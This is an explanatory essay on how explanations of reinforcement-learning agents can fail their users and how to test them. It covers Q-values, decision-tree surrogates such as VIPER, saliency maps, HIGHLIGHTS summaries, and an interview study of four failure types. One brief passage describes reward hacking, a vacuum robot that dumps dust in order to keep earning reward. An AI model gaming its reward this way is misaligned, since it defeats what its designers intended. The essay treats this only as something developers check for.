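# How explanations of reinforcement-learning agents fail their users, and how to test for it

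## What an explanation of a reinforcement-learning agent is for

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Go, control robots and drive cars in simulators. Most of the successful programs rely on neural networks, and nobody can tell why a neural network chose an action by reading its parameters. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to explain to people why such programs act as they do. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2025) reviewed 238 papers squarely within this field and found that only 55 included a study that showed their explanations to users.

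### A car at a junction

The agent is the program that learns. At each time step, it receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The world then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

Suppose an agent is driving a car towards a junction where the traffic light is red and a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb. The state includes the camera images and the car's speed, though strictly a camera captures only part of the state, called an observation. The agent can brake or keep its speed, and it brakes.

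Suppose its designers chose these rewards: +10 for getting across, −1 for each second of waiting, −20 for running a red light, −100 for hitting someone. The agent's aim is to collect as much as it can over time, so a small loss now can be worth taking. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward one step away counts at 90 per cent of its value, and a reward two steps away at 81 per cent. The Q-value of an action is the total that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, define it as an expected sum of discounted rewards. Written out term by term, that is

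$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \,\right]$$

where s is the present state, a the action taken in it, r₀ the reward for that step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The policy π chooses every later action, and 𝔼 stands for the average over all the ways things might turn out.

Suppose each step lasts one second and nothing after the junction counts. If the car brakes, it is penalized for four seconds of waiting and receives the +10 on the fifth step, for an expected return of about 3.1. If it keeps its speed, it enters the junction on the second step. There it receives −20 for running the red light, and +10 unless it hits the pedestrian, which the agent estimates has a one-in-ten chance of happening. The expected return is −18.9, so the car brakes.

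If the light is green but the pedestrian is still there, keeping speed is worth −0.9, and the car still brakes. It also brakes if the light is red and the pedestrian is gone, when keeping speed is worth −9. Either the red light or the pedestrian is enough to make the car brake, so when both are present, a bystander can't tell which one the agent is responding to. The difference shows up when the light is green and the agent estimates the chance of a collision at 5 per cent instead of 10. Keeping speed is then worth about 4, more than braking, and the car drives on towards the pedestrian.

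In a real agent, a neural network estimates the Q-values from experience, and the estimates can be wrong. Other training methods adjust the policy directly, and some of the agents they produce have no Q-values, which rules out explanations that rely on them.

### Why a driving agent is harder to explain than an image classifier

A policy turns a state into an action, much as an image classifier turns a picture into a label, and both are opaque because they use neural networks. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) points out that researchers can therefore apply many methods built for classifiers to agents with little change, but those methods don't account for time.

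Braking makes sense only because of what happens several seconds later, which the current image doesn't show. The agent may also need earlier images. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) note in *Decisions that Explain Themselves* that a car needs the last few camera images to work out which way a pedestrian is moving. The agent's action also changes what it sees next, whereas a classifier's label for one photograph has no effect on the next. For example, the car will be there when the light turns green if it stops, but not if it keeps its speed.

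Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent must pick up a key and carry it to the lock of the same colour, past squares of ice that sometimes bring a large penalty. A user asks why the agent moved right. The agent may have done so because it picked up the blue key some moves ago, or because the blue lock lies in that direction. If the user is asking about the ice, the answer may be that the agent puts speed above safety. All these answers can be true of the same move, and a method that looks only at the features of the current square will miss most of this information.

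Developers of a reinforcement-learning agent also have no list of correct actions. A classifier's developers have thousands of correctly labelled images, but nobody has marked "brake" as the right answer for a particular approach to a junction. Some explanation methods for classifiers need a labelled training set, so they have to be adapted. The larger difficulty is that a surprising action may be either a fault or foresight. Qing and colleagues give the example of a navigation agent that sends a driver on an odd detour without an explanation, when it may be avoiding a traffic jam.

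*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) found that a large portion of the field's techniques still came from work on classifiers, and that many of them explain a single action by the state in which the agent took it. Such explanations can be useful, but they cover only part of what someone at the junction might want to know.

### Six ways to explain one stop

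Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by training a policy that people can read, such as a short set of rules. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, warn that such simple models usually perform worse. Developers can instead train a network and explain it afterwards. An explanation can be global, covering the agent's behaviour as a whole, or local, covering a single decision.

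Surrogate models and policy summaries are mostly global. A surrogate model is a simple model, usually a decision tree, that researchers train to copy the policy in a form people can read. For the car, the tree might be "if the light is red, brake; if not, brake when a pedestrian is within ten metres; otherwise keep speed".

A policy summary is a small set of clips or moments meant to show how the agent behaves overall. HIGHLIGHTS, a method by Amir and Amir, picks the states with the largest gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions. The gap is 22 points at this junction and about 6 when the light is green and the crossing is empty, so the summary would probably include the stop.

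The remaining four kinds deal with the stop itself. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that the agent's output is most sensitive to. One common way to make one is to blur the image patch by patch and record how much the output changes. Here it might highlight the pedestrian, the traffic light or both, and the viewer would still have to work out how each related to the braking.

Reward decomposition splits a Q-value into parts, one for each kind of reward. The −18.9 for keeping speed is the sum of +8.1 for getting across, −9 for the risk to the pedestrian and −18 for the red light. A developer can see that the red light counts twice as much as the risk to the pedestrian.

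A counterfactual is an alternative state in which the agent would have acted differently. For the car, it is the same junction with a green light and an empty crossing, because the car would still brake if only one of them changed. It is hard to define how different or near two states are for an agent, though. *RACCER* (2023), which proposes a method for finding counterfactuals, points out that two states can look alike even when the agent can't easily get from one to the other. For example, a red light and a green one differ by a few pixels, but the car has no action that changes the light.

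A rationale is a sentence in ordinary language that gives a reason for an action, such as "I braked because someone is crossing". Some systems produce rationales by filling in a template with measurements taken from the agent, while others learn from explanations that people gave for the agent's actions.

### Faithful to the agent, usable by the person

That rationale is short and clear, and anyone can act on it, but it is misleading for the agent at this junction. A passenger who believes it will expect the car to stop just as reliably at a green light. A printout of every parameter in the network would be accurate, but nobody could use it. An explanation therefore has to be both faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the action, and usable, meaning that the person who receives it can do something with it.

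Faithfulness is easy to confuse with matching behaviour. Surrogate models are usually measured by fidelity, the share of states in which the surrogate chooses the same action as the policy it copies. A one-line tree that brakes at red lights would score 100 per cent at junctions with a red light, even though it has no rule about pedestrians. Milani and colleagues raise the same worry about methods that convert a network with memory into a small diagram of states and transitions. They write that the agent acts as if it were following the diagram but does not work that way inside.

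An agent can also perform well for bad reasons. In an experiment that Gajcin and Dusparic review, Greydanus and colleagues added a few pixels to the screens of Atari games to show the move an expert would most likely make. The trained agent played well, but saliency maps revealed that it was basing its decisions on those pixels, which would not help it in the ordinary game.

Usability requires separate evidence. Milani and colleagues list relevancy (whether an explanation gives insight to a particular audience) and cognitive load (the mental effort it takes to use). Both are hard to measure without people, but only 12 of the 49 papers in their survey included a user study. They add that asking users whether they *believe* an explanation helps is not enough, because a plausible but ungrounded rationale can also raise trust.

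The best-known statement of what a usable explanation should look like comes from outside reinforcement learning. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built a program that sorts messages into folders, explains each choice and lets the user correct it. They wanted users to form a good mental model, a person's own understanding of how a system works, which he or she uses to predict what it will do. Their explanations follow three principles:

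- Be sound: do not explain the model as if it were less complex than it is.
- Be complete: do not omit important information about the model.
- But don't overwhelm.

Making an explanation easier to read can make it less sound or less complete. Kulesza and colleagues give the example of explaining a neural network as if it were a decision tree, which is less sound because the tree is a different model. Their other example is explaining a model with 10,000 features as if it used only the ten most informative ones, which is less complete. But in earlier research that Kulesza and colleagues cite, people distrusted the least sound explanations and were less likely to attend to them, and they formed their best mental models with the most complete ones.

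Participants understood their program 52 per cent better than a second group understood a conventional system, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. But the program largely avoided the conflict by using a very simple classifier, which combines the size of each folder with how often each word appears in it. A word cloud and a bar chart could therefore account for nearly the whole prediction. They left open whether the approach suits other models. A deep network that drives a car can't be explained so simply. A sound account of the stop has to include the light, the pedestrian and how much each one influenced the decision. A complete account also has to include the cost of waiting, the discount factor, the earlier camera images and the estimated risk of a collision, which is more than a passenger could read before the car had passed the junction.

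There is some direct evidence that the conflict applies to agents. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, gave 124 people with no background in AI saliency maps, reward explanations, both or neither. Those who received both described the agent significantly better than those who received neither, which supports completeness. The study also confirmed the warning about overwhelming users.

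### Developers and end users

The right amount of detail depends on who is asking. Developers want to catch wrong decisions before anyone relies on the agent, and to find the limits of the training method behind those decisions. They also look for reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way its designers did not intend. Gajcin and Dusparic's example is a robot vacuum cleaner that throws its dust back out so that it can go on cleaning. A developer can spend an afternoon studying the split Q-values from the junction, notice that the red light counts for twice as much as the pedestrian, and change the rewards.

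An end user needs trust that rises and falls with the agent's actual reliability. The person in the driver's seat of a self-driving car, for example, can only decide whether to take over, and has a second or two to do so. The explanation "This car may not stop for pedestrians when the light is green" would serve that driver well. A developer would treat it as a bug report and would still have to find the cause.

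Most existing methods serve developers. Gajcin and Dusparic classify surrogate models and saliency maps as tools for developers and experts, and policy summaries as suitable for everyone. Wu and colleagues interviewed practitioners who needed explanations for both purposes and found four recurring failures: explanations oversimplify, do not transfer to new situations, repeat what human observers assumed, or overload their intended users.

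## The interviews that identified four failures

Wu and colleagues held 30-minute video interviews with ten people who frequently used explanation methods in their work on reinforcement learning. Their fields were recommender systems, game AI, wind farms, autonomous driving and reinforcement-learning research. The interviewers asked why the practitioners wanted explanations, which methods they used, what they thought of those methods and how they would improve them, but otherwise let them talk freely. Two researchers then coded the transcripts separately for recurring themes and discussed their findings until they agreed.

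The interviews lasted about five hours in total. Wu and colleagues used them to guide the design of their own explanation system, so they had a reason to listen for problems a new system could solve.

### What the practitioners wanted from an explanation

Wu and colleagues sorted the answers into three goals: finding abnormal behaviour, assessing the limitations of the training method, and supporting end users. To find abnormal behaviour, engineers usually watch the agent for decisions that look irrational, though one interviewee pointed out that such a decision may be correct. Another said engineers read the explanation to see whether there is persuasive reasoning behind the decision. That check only works if the explanation is faithful, because a bad decision can also come with a persuasive reason.

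One team's car kept colliding with other cars in roundabouts. The explanations suggested that the agent mistook the roundabout for an intersection and couldn't find the traffic lights, so the team built a separate module for roundabouts.

One interviewee's example of an end user's needs involved a car that keeps its speed while a pedestrian is crossing. The person in the driver's seat needs to know whether the car has calculated that it will miss the pedestrian or has ignored them.

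### Four complaints

The interviewees' complaints about existing methods fell into four groups.

| Failure (the study's name) | How it shows | Stated cause | Goals it harms | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversimplification ("simplism") | The explanation summarizes behaviour and omits the reasoning and details | A simple model mimics the agent | Finding abnormal behaviour; supporting end users | 3 |
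| Failure to transfer ("parochialism") | The explanation works in some cases but not in new situations | The explanation model has too little capacity or training data | Finding abnormal behaviour; supporting end users | 2 |
| Inconsistency from human labels ("subjectivism") | The explanation conflicts with what the agent does or can do | The explanation model learned from reasons that human observers gave for actions | Assessing limitations; supporting end users | 3 |
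| Overload ("formalism") | The explanation takes too much mental effort to understand | The explanation is abstract or mathematical | Supporting end users | 2 |

A practitioner who worked on games had used a decision tree as a surrogate model for a neural network. For simple behaviour, the tree produced explanations such as "Unit A attacks because it sees Unit B", which the practitioner called useless. When the units did something sophisticated, its explanations were obviously wrong.

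Failure to transfer involved a method for explaining an agent that played Atari games. The method worked on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* but not in all the games. Wu and colleagues found that it works well only when the features of a state can be expressed as yes-or-no values.

The best example of inconsistency from human labels came from a developer of self-driving cars. The developer's explanation system reported that the car had accelerated because the next traffic light was about to turn green and the car was concerned that it would not stay green for long. The developer didn't believe that the policy could make that inference and suspected that the car had sped up because the road ran downhill. Wu and colleagues found that the system had learned from human observers' explanations, and a human driver might well speed up for the reason it gave. But they report no test of the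 slope, so the downhill road remains the developer's guess.

As an example of overload, a developer described having to explain how saliency maps worked every time they were shown to end users. Even users who already knew how the maps worked could not easily tell how the highlighted parts had influenced the decision.

### How much ten interviews can support

Wu and colleagues list each of their ten interviewees under exactly one failure, with two or three people per failure. The interviewees also used different kinds of explanation method, so the four groups reflect their tools as much as their problems. The interviews can't show how often each failure occurs, or how often one tool has several of them.

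The interviews could also have missed some failures. If a problem affected one practitioner in ten, there would be about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) that a random sample of ten people included nobody who had it. Wu and colleagues don't describe their sample as random.

The interviews are better evidence for the complaints than for their stated causes. For failure to transfer and inconsistency from human labels, Wu and colleagues looked up which methods the dissatisfied practitioners were using and identified a feature that could explain the problem. They did not test whether changing that feature fixed it. All four failures are supposed to harm end users, but the interviewees were practitioners, who could only report how their users had reacted.

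Wu and colleagues also don't say which field one of the two practitioners who described failure to transfer works in. They quote him first on a recommender system whose explanations were wrong for some items, and then on an explanation method that failed at a roundabout, so he may work on both.

Wu and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on 1 December 2022 and revised it ten days later. It appears to have no journal or conference version, and no other group seems to have repeated the interviews. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) cite the paper for the system that came out of it, which they count among methods evaluated by their own developers.

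### Where the categories overlap

Wu and colleagues apply their labels inconsistently. In their literature review, they classify saliency maps as subjectivism, because the viewer has to make up a reason for the highlighted pattern. In the interviews, they classify the same maps as formalism, because users find them hard to interpret. Both complaints are fair, but the first doesn't match the table's cause of subjectivism, since nobody trains a saliency map on human explanations. Human opinion can enter an explanation when developers train the system or when someone reads its output, and each case needs a different test.

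Wu and colleagues also classify two other methods differently in the literature review and the interviews. Deterministic finite automata, which represent a policy as a diagram of states and transitions, move from simplism to formalism. Program search, which looks for a short readable program that imitates the policy, moves from simplism to parochialism.

The program search case suggests that the label applies to a particular use of a method, not to the method itself. The practitioner who complained had a recommender system and an explanation model trained on only a few examples. Puiutta and Veith describe an earlier test of the same technique in a racing simulator, where the resulting program had slower lap times than a neural network but drove better on tracks it had not been trained on. The test measured driving, not how well the program explained another agent's decisions, but the result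 makes it hard to blame the technique alone.

Oversimplification and failure to transfer are hard to tell apart, even in principle. Wu and colleagues attribute both to an explanation model with too little capacity. The game developer's decision tree, which was accurate for simple behaviour but wrong for sophisticated behaviour, could be an example of either.

Overload depends on who is reading, whereas the other three failures concern the content of an explanation and its relation to the agent. One interviewee had added a saliency map to a model for the strategy game *StarCraft II*, saw that the model was focusing on useless background, and fixed the training. The same person complained that users without the patience or background knowledge to follow an explanation tend to over-rely on it. The same explanation can therefore overload one reader and help another. An explanation can also be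 both hard to read and unfaithful, in which case it needs more than one label.

### What other researchers had already reported

Earlier reviews of the literature support parts of the classification. Puiutta and Veith found in 2020 that most methods mimic and simplify a complex model, which reduces accuracy or performance. They also complained that developers neglect the person who receives the explanation. Only five of the 13 methods they selected came with an evaluation of user satisfaction or usefulness.

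Wells and Bednarz (2021), in *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 25 studies and criticized the lack of user studies and the widespread use of toy examples. A method that has only worked on toy examples may well fail to transfer, though the review doesn't prove this. Hickling, Zenati and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications*, add that Wells and Bednarz found explanations with so much information that they could confuse people. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists this kind of problem as unsolved, noting that people who don't know a game may struggle to see why a highlighted feature matters.

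Milani and colleagues come closest to identifying all four failures. They warn that a surrogate model learns only from the situations its creators recorded and may not generalize to new ones. They also note that summaries leave out detail by design, that some readable policies take effort to learn to read, and that rationales learned from people can be plausible but invalid.

The two papers may not be independent, which weakens their agreement as evidence. Milani and colleagues' survey came out in February 2022, ten months before the interview study. Wu and colleagues do not cite it, but their literature review makes several of the same points in very similar wording. For instance, both papers describe saliency as "viewed as insufficient for explaining RL". If Wu and colleagues knew the survey before they coded the interviews, they may have found four failures partly because they had already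 read about them.

### When the agent has nothing to explain

More independent evidence comes from *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021). In it, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, who had spent several years in an explainable-AI programme run by DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, looked back on what had gone wrong.

They began with an agent that played *Amidar*, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while dodging enemies. The agent usually finished all or most of the first level, and some of its moves looked clever, such as turning into a side street just before an enemy reached it. The team wanted explanations of the form "it went west to avoid the enemy, and would have gone straight on if the enemy had not been there". But the agent did not react consistently when they changed the situation, and their program produced no sensible explanations.

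After a long search for bugs in the explanation program, Druce and colleagues tested the agent instead. They removed some or all of the enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, and moved the player to other places. The score fell sharply every time, even when there were no enemies. They concluded that the agent had memorized good moves for the situations it usually met and had no general rule for choosing a move. They compared the agent to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so and can't tell you what he would have done in a different scene.

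None of the four failures covers this case, because the fault lies in the agent. The case also casts doubt on how Wu and colleagues interpreted one interview. A practitioner reported that the explanation system gave similar explanations for two similar situations in which the agent made opposite decisions. Wu and colleagues blamed the human labels used to train the explanation system. They may be right, but a brittle agent like the one in *Amidar* could produce the same pattern. A developer who sees this pattern should test the agent in slightly altered situations before replacing the explanation method.

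Some agents are less brittle than others. Druce and colleagues trained agents on 10,000 variants of another game, *CoinRun*, then tested them on new ones. Agents trained with a method that adjusts the policy directly generalized to 90 per cent of the new variants, compared with 80 per cent for agents trained with the method used in *Amidar*, which estimates Q-values.

### Other failures outside the four

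Druce and colleagues also found that people can reject a correct explanation. In their final study, players with 50 to 100 hours of experience in *StarCraft II* defended a base and could hand part of the work to an agent. The researchers had rigged the agent to fail in about a third of the attacks. One hidden rule made it stop shooting when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Some participants understood the explanation of a failure and still rejected it because no human would fail that way. Others said the agent was scared or overwhelmed.

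Overall, the explanations improved participants' mental models and their results with the agent. But participants had more help than most users get, since they followed a guided tutorial and read explanations aloud before exploring on their own. The rejections also suggest why rationales learned from people are tempting. A driver might plausibly hurry for a green light, but an odd number of marines is a strange reason to stop shooting.

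An explanation can also be true but irrelevant. Druce and colleagues use a standard example from philosophy: the flowers died because the gardener didn't water them. They would also have survived if the Queen of England had watered them, but people don't find that a relevant explanation. Usually, many changes to a situation would have changed an agent's decision, and Druce and colleagues had no general way to rank them by relevance.

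Even relevant information may not help with the user's task. In the user study for *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), a method that produces images of counterfactual states, participants who saw the images understood the agents' strategies better but were no better at choosing the right agent for a given job.

Perhaps the most serious omission is that explanations can raise users' trust without improving their understanding. Wu and colleagues attribute over-reliance to overload, following the interviewee who worried about impatient users. But a plausible rationale that is easy to read can also cause over-reliance. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) uses its title phrase for the harmful effects that explanations have on users even when nobody intends to manipulate them. A developer who asks only whether an explanation is clear would miss these effects.

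Finally, users may want to ask a follow-up question. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) held 30-minute interviews with 26 practitioners in healthcare and policy who used explanations of predictive models, not of reinforcement-learning agents. According to Rachum and colleagues, all but one said that being unable to converse with explanations was a main frustration. Wu and colleagues' interviewees complained that existing methods lacked a user-friendly interface showing which explanation went with which decision. That complaint shaped the system Wu and colleagues built, but it is not one of the four failures.

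## Checking for oversimplification

Every surrogate model and policy summary has to leave something out to be readable. Checking one for oversimplification means finding out what it omits and whether the user needed it.

### How VIPER copies a policy into a tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, each of which usually compares one feature of the state with a threshold. Each path through the tests ends in a leaf that gives an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced VIPER, a popular method for copying a policy into such a tree, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They wanted trees mainly because a computer can prove facts about a tree much more easily than about a neural network.

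VIPER starts with a trained network and its Q-values. For a driving agent, the steps are:

1. Let the network drive in a simulator and record every state it visits.
2. Label each state with the action the network chooses there.
3. Weight each state by how much the worst action would cost.
4. Draw a training set in which states with larger weights come up more often, and fit a tree to it.
5. Let the tree drive, record the states it visits, label them with the network's choices, add them to the collection and return to step 3.

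After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in testing.

Step 5 matters because a tree that has learned only from the network's drives has no examples of what to do after its own mistakes. If it brakes late, the car ends up closer to the pedestrian than the network ever gets. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) fitted about 40,000 small policies to trained networks. On simple control tasks and simulated robots, copies trained only on the network's runs did worse than copies that were allowed to act and then corrected.

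The weight in step 3 is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where V(s) is the return the network expects from state s if it follows its own policy. At the junction, the weight is 22 when the light is red and a pedestrian is crossing, and about 6 when the light is green and the crossing is empty. The red-light state is therefore nearly four times as likely to enter the training set.

Bastani and colleagues prove a result that justifies this emphasis. At each state the tree visits, its action may lose some return compared with the network's choice, and these losses add up to the whole difference in reward between the tree and the network. A small tree should therefore use its few tests for the decisions where a wrong action loses the most return. On the Atari game *Pong*, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) for a perfect score, while the same procedure without weights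 needed 7,967.

For agents without Q-values, Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the probability the network gives each action. This measures how strongly the network prefers one action, which may not match how much the choice matters.

### What a small tree can't represent

In principle, a tree can grow until it represents a very complex policy. A tree that people can read has to stop much sooner, and how much it loses depends on the task. These are the trees that Bastani and colleagues extracted:

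| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified *Pong* | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari *Pong* | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The three-node tree has one test and two leaves, so anyone can understand it at a glance. The robot's tree would fill a book and overload the reader, but pruning such a tree brings back oversimplification. Scores in Atari *Pong* run from −21 to 21. A VIPER tree with 127 nodes scored 20, while the smallest tree, with 31 nodes, lost as many points as it won and scored 0.

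Trees grow so large partly because a test on a single feature can't express a relationship between two features. Suppose the network brakes when the pedestrian is less than two seconds away. That means 10 metres at 5 metres per second, and 20 metres at 10 metres per second. On a graph of distance against speed, this threshold is a sloping line, which the tree has to approximate with a staircase. A tree with only three or four steps will be wrong in many states near the line.

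A tree's features also need to mean something to its reader. The *Pong* tree uses quantities such as the ball's position and speed, not pixels. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) copied agents that play from images, using a neural network to compress each set of frames into 16 numbers. One test in their tree for *Ms. Pac-Man* is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. A reader can follow that test without knowing what it means, because the neural network, not the tree, interprets the image.

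Memory causes a different problem. Suppose a pedestrian walks behind a parked van and the car stays slow because the network has stored information about her. The current image shows an empty road, so a tree that uses only that image can't distinguish this moment from one in which nobody was there.

Researchers use finite-state surrogates for networks with memory. These are diagrams in which each circle stands for something the agent remembers, such as "pedestrian seen recently", and is paired with an action. Arrows show which observations move the agent between circles. The network's memory is a long list of numbers, so a small diagram has to merge many memories. If it merges "seen one second ago" with "seen ten seconds ago", it can't show when the car will speed up again. One of the practitioners who told Wu and colleagues that their explanations were superficial had used finite-state machines,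 though one complaint is weak evidence about the method.

### What a fidelity score can hide

Developers usually check a surrogate by its fidelity:

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{\pi}(s) = \pi(s)\}$$

Here S is a set of test states, π is the original policy and π̂ is the surrogate. The term in the sum is 1 where the two policies choose the same action and 0 where they don't. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization (2026)* notes that most surrogates only need to agree with the original on a finite set of cases. The score therefore depends on which states the developer collects, and it may not hold outside the training settings.

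Average fidelity can be misleading even on well-chosen states. Suppose a developer tests a tree on 1,000 states from the car's drives. In 980 of them the road is clear, and in the other 20 the car must brake for a pedestrian or a red light. The tree agrees with the network on 970 states, so its fidelity is 97 per cent. But it agrees on only 8 of the 20 states where the choice matters, or 40 per cent.

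If the network keeps its speed in all 980 clear states, a surrogate that has no tests and always keeps speed scores 98 per cent. This is higher than the tree's score, even though the surrogate never brakes. Qian and colleagues found an extreme case of this, in which some agents took the same action throughout the recorded games. Every surrogate matched those agents trivially, so the researchers rightly set those results aside.

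Small errors also add up over time. If a tree agrees with the network 98 per cent of the time at each step, and its errors are independent, its chance of matching a whole episode of 200 steps is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8 per cent. To have an even chance, it would need to agree on about 99.65 per cent of steps. Real errors are not independent, since a tree that makes an error at one step in a roundabout will probably make another at the next. More episodes will then match, but the rest will contain long runs of errors. A developer should therefore count the matching episodes directly instead of estimating their number from the average agreement per step.

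Many mismatches are harmless, but a single one can be disastrous. Bastani and colleagues prove this with an example in which an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The best reward is through a side door near the left end, and a reward almost as good is at the right end. The network moves the agent left and through the door.

Suppose each half of the corridor takes about 100 moves. A surrogate that always goes left matches the network on 99 of its 100 moves but misses the door and earns nothing. A surrogate that always goes right matches it on only one move in 100 but earns almost the full reward.

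Qian and colleagues found a milder mismatch between fidelity and return in *LunarLander*, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft. Their decision tree agreed with one network on 78 per cent of states but earned 46 per cent of the network's return. A logistic regression, which scores each action with a weighted sum of the features, agreed on 73 per cent of states and earned 198 per cent of the return. They concluded that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one.

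Prioritizing the surrogate's performance is sensible for someone who plans to use it as the pilot, but not for someone who wants to know why the network flies badly. A surrogate that earns twice as much reward as the network has evidently left out some of the network's bad flying.

A surrogate can also copy most of what a network does but miss the part that made the network worth using. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found this in networks that predict numbers, though it did not study agents. Some surrogates with high fidelity failed to reproduce the improvement in accuracy that set the network apart from simpler models, and in several cases they did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

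### What highlight clips leave out

A policy summary avoids some of these problems because it shows the agent's real behaviour. It can still oversimplify through its choice of moments. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, score the importance of a state by the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

For an agent that always picks the action with the highest Q-value, this is the same number as VIPER's weight.

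In experiments, HIGHLIGHTS processed 50 simulated games of *Ms. Pac-Man* and kept the five most important moments so far, replacing the least important whenever it found a more important one. It showed each one in a 40-step clip that ended ten steps after the moment, so that viewers could see what led up to it and what followed.

All five clips of the car might show it stopping at a red light while someone crosses. Amir and Amir therefore added a diversity rule. The program compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one only if the new moment is more important. Another red-light stop can then replace only the red-light clip already there, so a roundabout clip can stay even if it is less important.

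Participants picked the stronger of two agents more accurately from HIGHLIGHTS clips than from random ones, and the diversity rule helped further when the agents were hard to tell apart. But five clips of 40 steps leave out nearly all of the agent's routine behaviour and don't show how often each situation arises. Amir and Amir noticed that participants sometimes justified their choice by a single event, and recommend telling viewers how likely such events are.

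Nor do the clips give reasons: a clip of the stop leaves open whether the light or the pedestrian made the car brake.

The selection of clips can also bias the viewer's overall impression. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning (2019)* reports that people misjudged agents when they saw only good moments or only bad ones. Some people who saw clips of low points and rare events believed that all the agents failed equally.

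A more serious problem is that the importance score comes from the agent's own estimates. The car that drives on towards a pedestrian at a green light does so because it estimates the chance of a collision at only 5 per cent. Its two Q-values then differ by less than 1 point, compared with about 6 at an empty crossing. HIGHLIGHTS would therefore rank the empty crossing above the moment a safety reviewer most needs to see. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent may not recognize the states that people consider important.

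They also warn that the score may not make sense when an agent has many possible actions. For example, if the car could swerve into a barrier, the gap would be huge at every moment on a motorway, even though the agent would never swerve.

More recent methods still have to leave out most of the agent's behaviour. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning (2025)* chooses examples for the variety of behaviour they show, and *From Actions to Words (2025)* replaces the clips with a written summary.

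### How viewers fill in the gaps

Viewers have to guess what the agent does in situations a summary omits, and their guesses differ. Suppose the clips show the car stopping for pedestrians at red lights. One viewer may conclude that the car's goal is to protect people and expect it to stop for them at a green light too. Another may expect it to stop only at junctions that look like the ones in the clips.

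Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, tested what happens when a method for selecting examples makes the wrong assumption about how viewers guess an agent's actions. They wrote two programs to stand in for viewers. One used inverse reinforcement learning, working out which rewards the agent seemed to be pursuing and then planning how to get them. The other used imitation, finding similar states in the summary and predicting the same action. For each program, they built a selection method that chose the examples most useful to it.

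The researchers tested every combination of program and summary on a grid of coloured tiles, a small *Pac-Man* maze and a simulator of HIV treatment. The programs generally predicted the agent best from the summaries designed for them. With the grid summaries that the researchers later showed to people, the goal-inferring program answered every test question correctly from its own summary and 22 per cent from the other one. The imitating program answered 78 per cent correctly from its own and 11 per cent from the other.

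A mismatch does not always do that much damage. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues reported in *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (2019) that some summaries for *Pac-Man* and HIV treatment worked fairly well for both programs, though none did for the grid.

The researchers then gave summaries to 147 people and asked them to predict the agent's actions in new states. In the HIV treatment task, 78 per cent of participants described doing something like imitation, and only one participant described inferring a goal. Those who saw the summary designed for imitation were right 45 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for those who saw the other summary and 25 per cent for random guessing.

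On the grid, the type of summary made no difference to accuracy (38 and 37 per cent correct, with random guessing at 20). How people reasoned did matter, since those who described inferring a goal were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for those who described imitation. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told in the instructions that it navigated only by the colour of the tiles.

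Matching the summary to the viewer helped in one of two tasks, and even then people were wrong more often than not. Anyone who relies on a summary should ask a few intended users to predict the agent's behaviour in situations the clips don't show.

### Four checks, in order

A good first check is fidelity weighted by importance, which takes little extra work once a surrogate exists. The score is the total weight of the states where the surrogate agrees with the agent, divided by the total weight of all the states. In the example of the 1,000 states, giving each of the 20 critical states a weight of 22 and each of the others a weight of 1 lowers the tree's score from 97 to 80 per cent.

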